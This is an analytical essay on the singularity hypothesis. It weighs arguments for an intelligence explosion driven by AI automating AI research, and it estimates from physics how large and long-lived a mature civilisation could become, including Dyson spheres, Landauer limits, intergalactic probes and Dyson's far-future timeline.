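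The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods are hard to extend. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but having more children doesn't produce superhuman intelligence. Similarly, making a brain simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers now use machine learning and replace their best models every few months, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

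For the third premise, Chalmers imagined a chain of machines, each designed by the one before. If every machine in the chain is significantly more intelligent than its designer, a long enough chain reaches superintelligence. This works only if the gains don't shrink along the way, so he assumed what he called the proportionality thesis. It implies, for example, that a designer who is 10 per cent more intelligent can build machines at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the original designer could.

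Chalmers recognised that this was the easiest place to attack the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 published responses and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this point.

Proportionality also depends on how one measures intelligence. A quantity that doubles with each generation on one scale rises by equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so the same history can look explosive or steady. To avoid this problem, Chalmers replaced intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If programming ability explodes, abilities that depend on it will explode too. He thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

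Even if proportionality holds, it gives only exponential growth when each generation takes equally long. Chalmers got faster growth by adding a speed explosion, an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose the speed of computers doubles after every two years of design work, measured in the time the designers experience. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would eventually stop this. The calculation also assumes that only designing faster chips takes time, but building the factories to make them does too.

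### Returns above, at and below one

Good's argument leaves one number unspecified, the returns to better AI. This is the percentage by which the amount of improvement AI systems produce each year rises when the systems become 1 per cent better.

Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. The second doubling needs twice as much improvement, because ability must rise from 2 to 4 rather than from 1 to 2. With returns of 1, systems that are twice as good improve ability twice as fast, so the second doubling takes another year. With returns of 1.5, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the second doubling takes eight and a half months. With returns of 0.5, the rate rises by a factor of 1.4 and the second doubling takes seventeen months.

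| Returns | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable. With returns of 1.5, all the remaining doublings would happen within the next five or six weeks, and ability would then be infinite. This is hyperbolic growth again, and as with population, something left out of the calculation must stop it.

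Growth with returns of 0.5 fizzles in that it keeps slowing down, but it still produces a thousandfold gain within a lifetime. Diminishing returns can be much harsher. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even an endless series of generations would gain only about 21 per cent overall.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, attacks the argument's assumptions about growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he thinks the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

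Good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research productivity behind those doublings fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

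The chip figures weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion less than they seem to. Over 43 years, research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, returns would have been well above one even though ideas were getting harder to find. But denser chips don't supply more chip engineers, and the dispute is over whether better AI supplies more AI researchers.

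A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper made a more general version of this reply. He cited work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which standard growth models produce hyperbolic growth despite strongly diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most human work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that anyone can overcome them by assuming faster growth but then needs evidence for that assumption. He also said his subject was machine intelligence, not the economy. The first answer is fair, but the second is weaker because economists now apply the same equations to AI research.

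Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks could limit the acceleration. If machines could do nine-tenths of the work instantly but couldn't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would become only ten times faster. Another commenter replied that AI researchers can often work around a shortage. If data runs short, for instance, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computers to generate more. This seems right for some inputs, though a shortage of power stations or chip factories seems harder to work around. Even so, a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which many people would call an intelligence explosion even if it went no further.

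Physical limits count against unlimited growth in intelligence, but not against growth well past the human level. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but he sees no reason to think evolution has brought human brains close to it.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

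The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, which makes this the weakest of Thorstad's objections. The lack of a clear scale also makes the singularitarian phrase "a thousand times more intelligent" hard to interpret.

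Thorstad is more convincing about the lack of positive evidence. Chalmers supported proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a modest difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

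In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom modelled the speed of progress as skilled design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as machines improve, and he pointed to computers having doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. In a 2022 working paper with the same title as his later article, Thorstad objected that the effort had actually risen eighteenfold. Bostrom's mistake is serious because he used the trend as evidence that improvement gets easier.

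Thorstad shows that the philosophers had not made their case for an intelligence explosion, but his objections don't establish that returns are below one. Settling that requires measuring the returns, and until recently AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure them.

### AI systems in AI research

Most of the current figures come from two companies that sell AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a policy paper hosted by the research group GovAI, cites several of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, collects others.

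| Measurement | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its models complete with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About eightfold increase, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
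| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding | 100-fold increase in six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model | About fourfold | Anthropic staff, in a survey |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, in a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems |

Every figure in the table comes from a company reporting on itself or from workers estimating their own productivity. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. OpenAI said the same month that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

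None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Claude could write most of Anthropic's code while people still made the decisions that determine how fast research goes, and an engineer who adds eight times as much code may not make eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from the same month, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

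Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that software has to become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so 15 per cent more effort should eventually bring 15 per cent more efficiency. The feedback therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

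Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

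This conclusion is quite sensitive to the inputs. One of the estimates they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a 9 per cent gain would exceed it. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would come to only 4 or 5 per cent a point. The measurements therefore don't show a self-sustaining loop, though they can't yet rule one out.

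A loop could also pass the threshold and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, so this progress may come in spurts. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so benefiting from them would require more computers. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, so a shortage of computers for experiments could hold back even a very large machine workforce.

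Rapid progress alone is not evidence of a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original, and when it is below one, the effects die away. The number can pass one before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is below one if companies keep spending more on people and computers. Counting new models or tracking rising test scores therefore won't show whether the number is above one.

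The policy paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* takes a more alarmed view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper argues that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reports that the authors think AI could automate most months-long AI research projects within two years.

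The paper is good evidence that informed people, including some inside the companies, take an explosion seriously. It is weaker evidence that one is coming, because it relies partly on the same company figures. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper's signatories accept that limited hardware, hard-to-automate work and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, and that those employed by AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

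People might also stop an intelligence explosion on purpose. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that humans, or the machines themselves, would decide not to build the next generation of machines. Local opposition to data centres had some effect in early 2026, when developers cancelled at least twenty American projects in three months.

### From faster research to technological maturity

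An explosion in AI research would not by itself bring technological maturity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy. Software that is very good at improving software might still be mediocre at biology, where experiments are slow and results are hard to check. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports a similar reservation from the policy paper, that breakthroughs could take time to have an effect because someone has to build the supply chains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), accordingly treats the explosions in technology and industry as separate from progress in AI.

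If all of these explosions happened, they would bring a civilisation to its physical limits sooner without raising those limits. Suppose one civilisation reaches maturity in 50 years and another in 10,000, and both then last a billion years. The faster one's head start is about a hundred-thousandth of its history, so over deep time the speed of the explosion hardly changes how much either could achieve.

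We also can't infer from the returns to AI research what a mature civilisation would do with its abilities. A return of 1.5 is compatible with a civilisation that settles the galaxy, stays at home or destroys itself within a year, and with one that lasts a century or a trillion years. MacAskill and Moorhouse list value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to dislodge, and the governance of space as separate challenges.

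## Calculating from physics how large the future could be

To estimate how large a technologically mature civilisation could become, singularitarians usually calculate from physics, whose limits would bind even a superintelligence.

### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised nanotechnology, calls this method exploratory engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe it as working out which techniques fit known physics and might plausibly come within human reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, they use it to ask whether people could settle other galaxies. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

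Anders Sandberg explained the procedure in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). Unlike an ordinary engineer, who starts with the available materials and a budget, an exploratory engineer starts with materials that could exist, relies on well-understood physics, ignores the cost and adds a safety factor wherever a number is uncertain. Future engineers may find the resulting design crude, but if it would work, people could do at least that much. Known physics can therefore be used to set a lower limit on what is possible.

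Sandberg's example is the Moon rocket. In the late 1930s, members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out on paper how a solid-fuel rocket could take someone to the Moon and back. After the war they revised the plan, using what they had learned from German V-2 rockets. Apollo's engineers built something quite different, but a reader of the first plan could have known thirty years early that a Moon landing was feasible, without knowing anything about Kennedy or the Saturn V.

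This is how singularitarians answer the puzzle of predicting past the horizon. Vinge's wall may hide the path that history will take, but we can still know something about the range of possible outcomes. The answer seems right, within limits, but the example of the Moon rocket makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people tend to remember the paper designs that worked.

### Why anyone would want a galaxy

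Calculations from physics can show that the future could reach at least a certain size, but not that it will. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that prediction is hard because we don't know what goals future people will have, so he looks for limits instead. To conclude that a civilisation will settle the galaxy, one also needs some reason to think that future agents will want the galaxy's resources.

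The usual reason is that matter and energy help with almost any goal. A mind can do more with two stars than with one, whether it wants to prove theorems or make people happy. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument about machines in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it.

The argument is weaker for goals that are easy to satisfy. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, on aleph.se, Sandberg lists "modest futures", in which people live idyllic lives and do nothing very strange, and notes that these don't reach very far. A civilisation devoted to looking after the Earth's biosphere might build enormous structures to protect it from a brightening Sun, yet never settle another star.

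Armstrong and Sandberg rely on a variety of possible motives instead of a universal one. Space enthusiasts, some religious groups and utilitarians who want to maximize happiness might each launch probes if they had the resources. Dissidents might flee so far that the expansion of space would prevent anyone from catching them. A government might send "police probes" ahead to stop them, but it would then have spread across the universe itself.

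This is a better argument because it needs only one group with the means and the desire, but it assumes that nobody can stop that group at home. By their figures, launching a single small probe at half the speed of light takes about 10²¹ joules. That is more energy than humanity now uses in a year, so a government could hardly miss it. A civilisation that used all the Sun's light would collect that much energy in less than three millionths of a second. The argument is fairly strong for a rich and loosely governed civilisation, and weak for one where a single authority controls all the machinery.

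### Turning sunlight into computation

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg propose capturing most of this by taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into a Dyson sphere of thin mirrors, which would concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Their calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a third of the captured energy becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power lifts material into space, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. Each new collector sends power back to the mines, so the work speeds up. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

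To convert this power into computation, forecasters use a limit that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived in 1961. Before a computer erases a bit of memory, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 either way. The memory now has one possible state instead of two, which lowers its entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The computer must therefore give off heat. The minimum for each bit is:

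E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Dividing the Sun's output by E gives the largest number of bits that a Dyson sphere could erase each second:

At 300 K, about room temperature: E = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and 3.8 × 10²⁶ / E ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second

At 3 K, just above the temperature of empty space: E = 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules, and 3.8 × 10²⁶ / E ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second

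The colder computer would have great trouble getting rid of its heat, although it looks a hundred times more efficient. At 300 K, a sphere with a radius a little less than twice the Earth's distance from the Sun could radiate away the Sun's entire output. At 3 K, the sphere would need a radius of about half a light year, because cold surfaces radiate very little and the sky is already at 2.7 K. Building it from iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would still take about as much iron as the mass of the Sun. A civilisation that wanted to compute at 3 K would therefore have to use its energy much more slowly, which is one reason some writers imagine waiting until after the stars have died.

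The Landauer limit also differs from the Moon rocket, which was a design and so gave a lower bound on what is possible. The limit is an upper bound on the efficiency of computers that erase bits, and nobody has designed a large computer that reaches it. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, could do better by avoiding most erasures. The achievable efficiency may also be lower than the Landauer limit implies. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that engineers' difficulties with new kinds of hardware may come from limits that nobody has yet identified.

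### Turning computation into lives

The last step is to divide by the computation that one human mind needs. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses about 10²³ operations per person per year, or a few times 10¹⁵ a second, based on a 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to match what the brain can do. Copying a particular person's brain might take far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation gives estimates that depend on how much biological detail the copy must include. The table assumes, generously, that each operation erases only one bit.

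| What the computer must reproduce | Operations per second for one mind | Minds per Dyson sphere at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| What the brain can do (Carlsmith) | about 10¹⁵ | 10³² |
| A network of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10⁴ |

The answer changes by 28 orders of magnitude between the first row and the last. By comparison, cooling the computer from 300 K to 3 K changes it by two orders of magnitude, and astronomers know the Sun's output to within about 1 per cent. With the last row's figure, a Dyson sphere would support about 13,000 people.

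The last row matters because the physicist Richard Jones, who writes the blog Soft Machines, argues that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, not the neuron. Engineers design microchips so that one can simulate the ones and zeros and ignore the electrons. Nothing in evolution required the brain's levels to be separated in this way, so there may be no digital layer to copy. If so, copying a brain would require much more detail than the first two rows allow. This objection applies only to copying brains, and a machine could have a mind without being a copy of a brain.

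Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, bases his estimate on power use instead of a count of operations. He assumes that a digital mind would need about 20 watts, as a human brain does, so 1 per cent of the Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²³ of them. This method seems safer, because brains do run on 20 watts. Present hardware gives a similar answer. An AI chip that uses roughly a kilowatt can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if Carlsmith's figure is right, the Sun's full output could power nearly 4 × 10²³ minds on today's chips. If each chip weighed a kilogram, together they would weigh slightly more than Mercury.

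Both calculations assume that a computer can have a mind that counts as a life. Sandberg conceded on Hear This Idea that exploratory engineering has not proved that brain emulation is possible. Researchers can scan small pieces of brain, but they can't yet turn the scans into a working emulation because they don't know how to read each neuron's settings from them. He added that some philosophers would deny that even a perfect emulation could be conscious. If they are right, the number of digital lives is zero no matter how many operations the Sun can power.

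Estimates for biological people vary widely too. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allowed ten billion people per star. aleph.se gives at least ten trillion for habitats in our solar system. Newberry gets 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹) by multiplying a conservative figure for the Earth's capacity by two billion, since the Sun's output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The highest figure is two billion times the lowest because Bostrom's is close to the number of people that one planet could support, while Newberry assumes that people would use nearly all of the star's light. The difference doesn't come from any disagreement about physics or minds.

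### Lives lost per century of delay

Bostrom used such figures in 2003 to estimate the cost of settling space later than we could. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so each century of delay wastes a century of their energy. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If a life lasts about a century, the biological calculation is:

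10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ lives lost per century of delay

That is over ten trillion lives a second. For digital minds, he assumed that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain needs 10¹⁷:

10¹³ stars × (10⁴² / 10¹⁷) minds per star = 10³⁸ lives lost per century of delay

He took the 10⁴² figure from Robert Bradbury's idea of a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested Dyson spheres made of computers. It is about a hundred thousand times lower than the Landauer limit at room temperature, but it assumes nanotechnology of the kind Drexler described. Counting digital people instead of biological ones multiplies the result by 10¹⁵. Bostrom said his argument depended only on the numbers being huge, and even the biological figure is huge. Physics can't settle whether failing to create these people is a moral loss.

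In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated the whole future instead of one century, and this time he assumed the Landauer limit. About 10²⁰ stars within reach, each powering 10⁴⁷ operations a second for 10¹⁸ seconds (some 30 billion years), would give 10⁸⁵ operations. He estimated that simulating a hundred-year life takes 10²⁷ operations, so the total would be enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. As Newberry notes, Bostrom's estimate without digital minds was 10³⁵ lives. If a simulation had to follow every molecule, the same calculation would give about 3 × 10³² digital lives, fewer than the 10³⁵ biological ones.

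Mistakes are also easy to make with numbers this large. Newberry's report, a working draft, puts the Milky Way's capacity at about 10²⁵ biological people, but his own figure of 20 quintillion people per star, multiplied by 100 billion stars, gives 2 × 10³⁰. An error of five orders of magnitude would be obvious in an estimate of the Earth's population, but it is hard to notice here.

### Launching probes to other galaxies

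The title *Eternity in six hours* refers to how long a Dyson sphere would have to collect energy to launch probes to every galaxy within their range. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from the material it finds. The replicator would land on a planet or asteroid, build a new Dyson sphere and send its own probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

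A launcher at home accelerates the probes, but each one needs a rocket to stop at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg consider three kinds of rocket. Their preferred replicator weighs 30 grams, but they also do the calculations for a 500-tonne replicator, the weight in a detailed 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas.

| Rocket for stopping | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies in range | Energy collection, 30 g replicator | Energy collection, 500 t replicator |
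|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Comparing the last two columns shows the method at its best. The heavier replicator has about 17 million times the mass, which increases the time required from hours to millennia, but a few thousand years hardly matter on a journey that takes billions of years.

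The calculation is much more sensitive to some of its other assumptions. A fission rocket must start with about a million times the replicator's mass to stop from half the speed of light, and this ratio grows exponentially as the engine becomes less efficient. If the engine turned half as much of its fuel into energy, a 30-gram replicator would need a probe of some 9,500 tonnes instead of about 31 tonnes.

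Dust is another danger, because at 99 per cent of the speed of light even a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They say that travel beyond our group of galaxies would then become problematic. By their formula, however, fewer than two probes per galaxy would be enough at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and ten times the dust would raise that to at most about a thousand.

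### How slowly the reachable universe shrinks

Most of the universe is already out of reach, however good the probes are. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this distance as 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. He calls the region inside it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light from there reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are beyond this boundary.

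The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or about one part in five billion of the total. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent, and waiting a billion years 20 per cent. A year of preparation would be worth the wait if it made the ships even one part in five billion faster, or made success that much more likely.

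Bostrom's figures for delay and Ord's percentages describe much the same situation. Bostrom's loss of 10²³ lives a century sounds catastrophic, while Ord's loss of a five-billionth a year sounds trivial, because Bostrom gives a total and Ord gives a proportion. Ord's figures cover only the galaxies that move out of reach, while Bostrom's cover the starlight that goes unused in the meantime. The starlight lost each year is also a tiny fraction of the total, since stars will shine for trillions of years.

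Speed makes far more difference than the date of departure. A ship that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light can, and so a thousandth of the volume, or roughly 20 million galaxies. Maintaining speed requires continued propulsion, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. This is partly why Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, which coast all the way, have a range of only 4 billion light years, about half the range Ord calculates for a ship that maintains half the speed of light.

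Settlers who went more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe could never return or send a message home. A total for that whole region therefore includes places that could never all take part in one society. Ord also warns that values might drift so far over such long periods that we might no longer want to say the original civilisation had survived.

All these distances depend on the assumption that the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, which keeps the expansion accelerating for ever. Ord says this is "not settled science" and that the limits would need a new analysis if the acceleration stopped.

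### Physically possible and technically possible

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that enthusiasts treat whatever is physically possible as if it were technically possible. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, but it is technically possible only if people can build each of the successive tools needed to achieve it.

Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a design fits known physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it. They therefore assume that, in the long run, people will be able to do anything that happens in nature and automate any task that anyone can perform. Most of the paper's conclusions depend on these two assumptions rather than on physics.

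*Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that fundamental physical limits would allow computers on Earth to perform 10⁴⁰ operations a year, enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers. Physics therefore restricts us little in the near term, and if growth stops long before that point, it will be because of engineering limits.

Nanotechnology is the best test so far of exploratory engineering, which Drexler developed largely to argue for it. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated how gears and bearings made of diamond-like material would behave if machines could assemble them atom by atom. According to Sandberg, Drexler chose diamond because its behaviour is easy to calculate, and did not claim that it was the best way to proceed. Kurzweil was less cautious, and in 2005 he expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025.

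Digital matter hasn't arrived. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* considers three explanations, one of which is that a hostile scientific establishment held it back, as Drexler's supporters claim. Jones replies that American quarrels didn't constrain researchers in China, who would have built it by now if it were easy. He thinks it more likely that the theorists underestimated the practical difficulties. He listed six of these in 2005 and sees little progress on them since.

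His third explanation is the most damaging to the method. Drexler pointed to living cells as proof that molecular machines are possible. Jones agrees, but says that cells work on different principles from gears. At that scale, in warm water, molecules constantly collide with everything, surfaces stick together and inertia hardly matters. Cells exploit these conditions by using molecules that assemble themselves and change shape. The molecular devices that chemists have made, such as structures folded from DNA, also look more like biology than clockwork. Cells therefore prove that soft, wet machines are possible, but are much weaker evidence for diamond ones.

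*Identifying Nanotechnology in Society* similarly argues that the physics and chemistry of surfaces at this scale undermine the picture of atoms as building blocks. This is a problem for Sandberg's safety factors, because making a part ten times stronger can allow for an uncertain number but not for an effect that is missing from the calculation.

Thirty years without success is weak evidence that people couldn't build Drexler's machines in ten thousand years, but it does show that a careful argument from physics can give almost no guidance about dates. Jones expects "stubborn physics" to prevent Kurzweil's singularity. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) goes further and suggests that technology may plateau at a fairly ordinary level, on Earth and anywhere else it develops. That is hard to rule out, though there is little evidence for it so far beyond signs that engineering progress may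 be slowing.

Jones's point about cells also applies to the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg note that an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak, which makes more acorns. But an acorn grows with soil, air, water and useful microbes around it, and it never has to make a computer or a nuclear rocket. The only system known to make those is an industrial economy of billions of people. Freitas's 500-tonne design is a more serious answer, because he worked through the stages of copying, which would take 500 years, but nobody has built anything like it. The project would still be possible, though slower, if the smallest workable replicator weighed a million tonnes, but probes can't settle anything if machines need a whole economy around them to copy themselves.

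The probes would also have to last. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can remain inert on a trip to another star, they can do so on a trip to another galaxy, since the only difference is a longer wait. The Voyager spacecraft have been flying since 1977, and a billion years is about twenty million times as long. Over that time, slow processes that engineers can ignore in Voyager, such as radiation damage to stored data, might ruin a probe. Ord suggests self-repair and spare probes. Spares help against independent accidents such as collisions, but not against a flaw that every copy shares, and engineers could not run a billion-year test before launch to find one.

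## Calculating how long intelligence could last

Some physicists have tried to calculate whether intelligent beings with a finite supply of matter and energy could go on thinking for ever. Their calculations extend far beyond a billion years. Singularitarians took their persistence claim from this work. It is the best test case for careful calculations about deep time, because nineteen years after the first detailed answer appeared, astronomers made a discovery directly relevant to it.

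### Dyson's assumptions and timetable

Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed the Dyson sphere, gave that first answer in a series of lectures. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) complained that the few existing papers on the end of the universe were apologetic or jocular in style, and he wanted to make the subject respectable. He assumed that the laws of physics don't change with time and that physicists already know the relevant ones.

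He had good evidence for the first. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon became a natural nuclear reactor, and its neutrons destroyed most of the samarium-149 in the ore. The ratio of that isotope to samarium-147 is normally about 0.9, but at Oklo it is about 0.02. Physicists can use this to calculate how readily samarium-149 absorbed neutrons then, and the result agrees with measurements in modern reactors.

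The agreement is informative because samarium-149 absorbs slow neutrons so strongly only when their energy is near a tenth of an electronvolt. That energy is the difference between two binding energies, each about ten billion times larger, so even a slight change in the nuclear or electric forces would have shifted it. Dyson concluded that these forces can't have changed by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He noted that the test doesn't cover gravity.

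Dyson admitted that no experiment could support his second assumption. He thought the most serious uncertainty was whether protons eventually decay, which would dissolve all matter into radiation. For simplicity he assumed they don't, although he added a late note that several new theories implied they do. Nobody has yet seen a proton decay, and experiments show that the average lifetime of a proton is at least about 10³⁴ years.

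He then worked out what would happen to an expanding universe if nobody interfered with it. Most of the early dates come from simple estimates. For example, another star could pull the Earth away from the Sun if it passed roughly within the Earth's orbit. Given how far apart stars are and how fast they move, such an encounter should take about 10¹⁵ years to happen. The later dates mostly depend on quantum tunnelling, which occasionally lets a particle cross a barrier it doesn't have the energy to climb.

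| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The longest-lived stars have burned out and cooled | 10¹⁴ |
| Passing stars have pulled planets away from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
| Most stars have escaped from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| Black holes as heavy as the Sun have evaporated | 10⁶⁴ |
| Solid rock flows like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ |
| Nuclear reactions have turned all matter into iron | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Objects larger than a grain of dust have collapsed into black holes | 10^(10²⁶) |

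If protons decay, the last three events may never happen. The last one also depends on how small a black hole can be, which Dyson had to guess.

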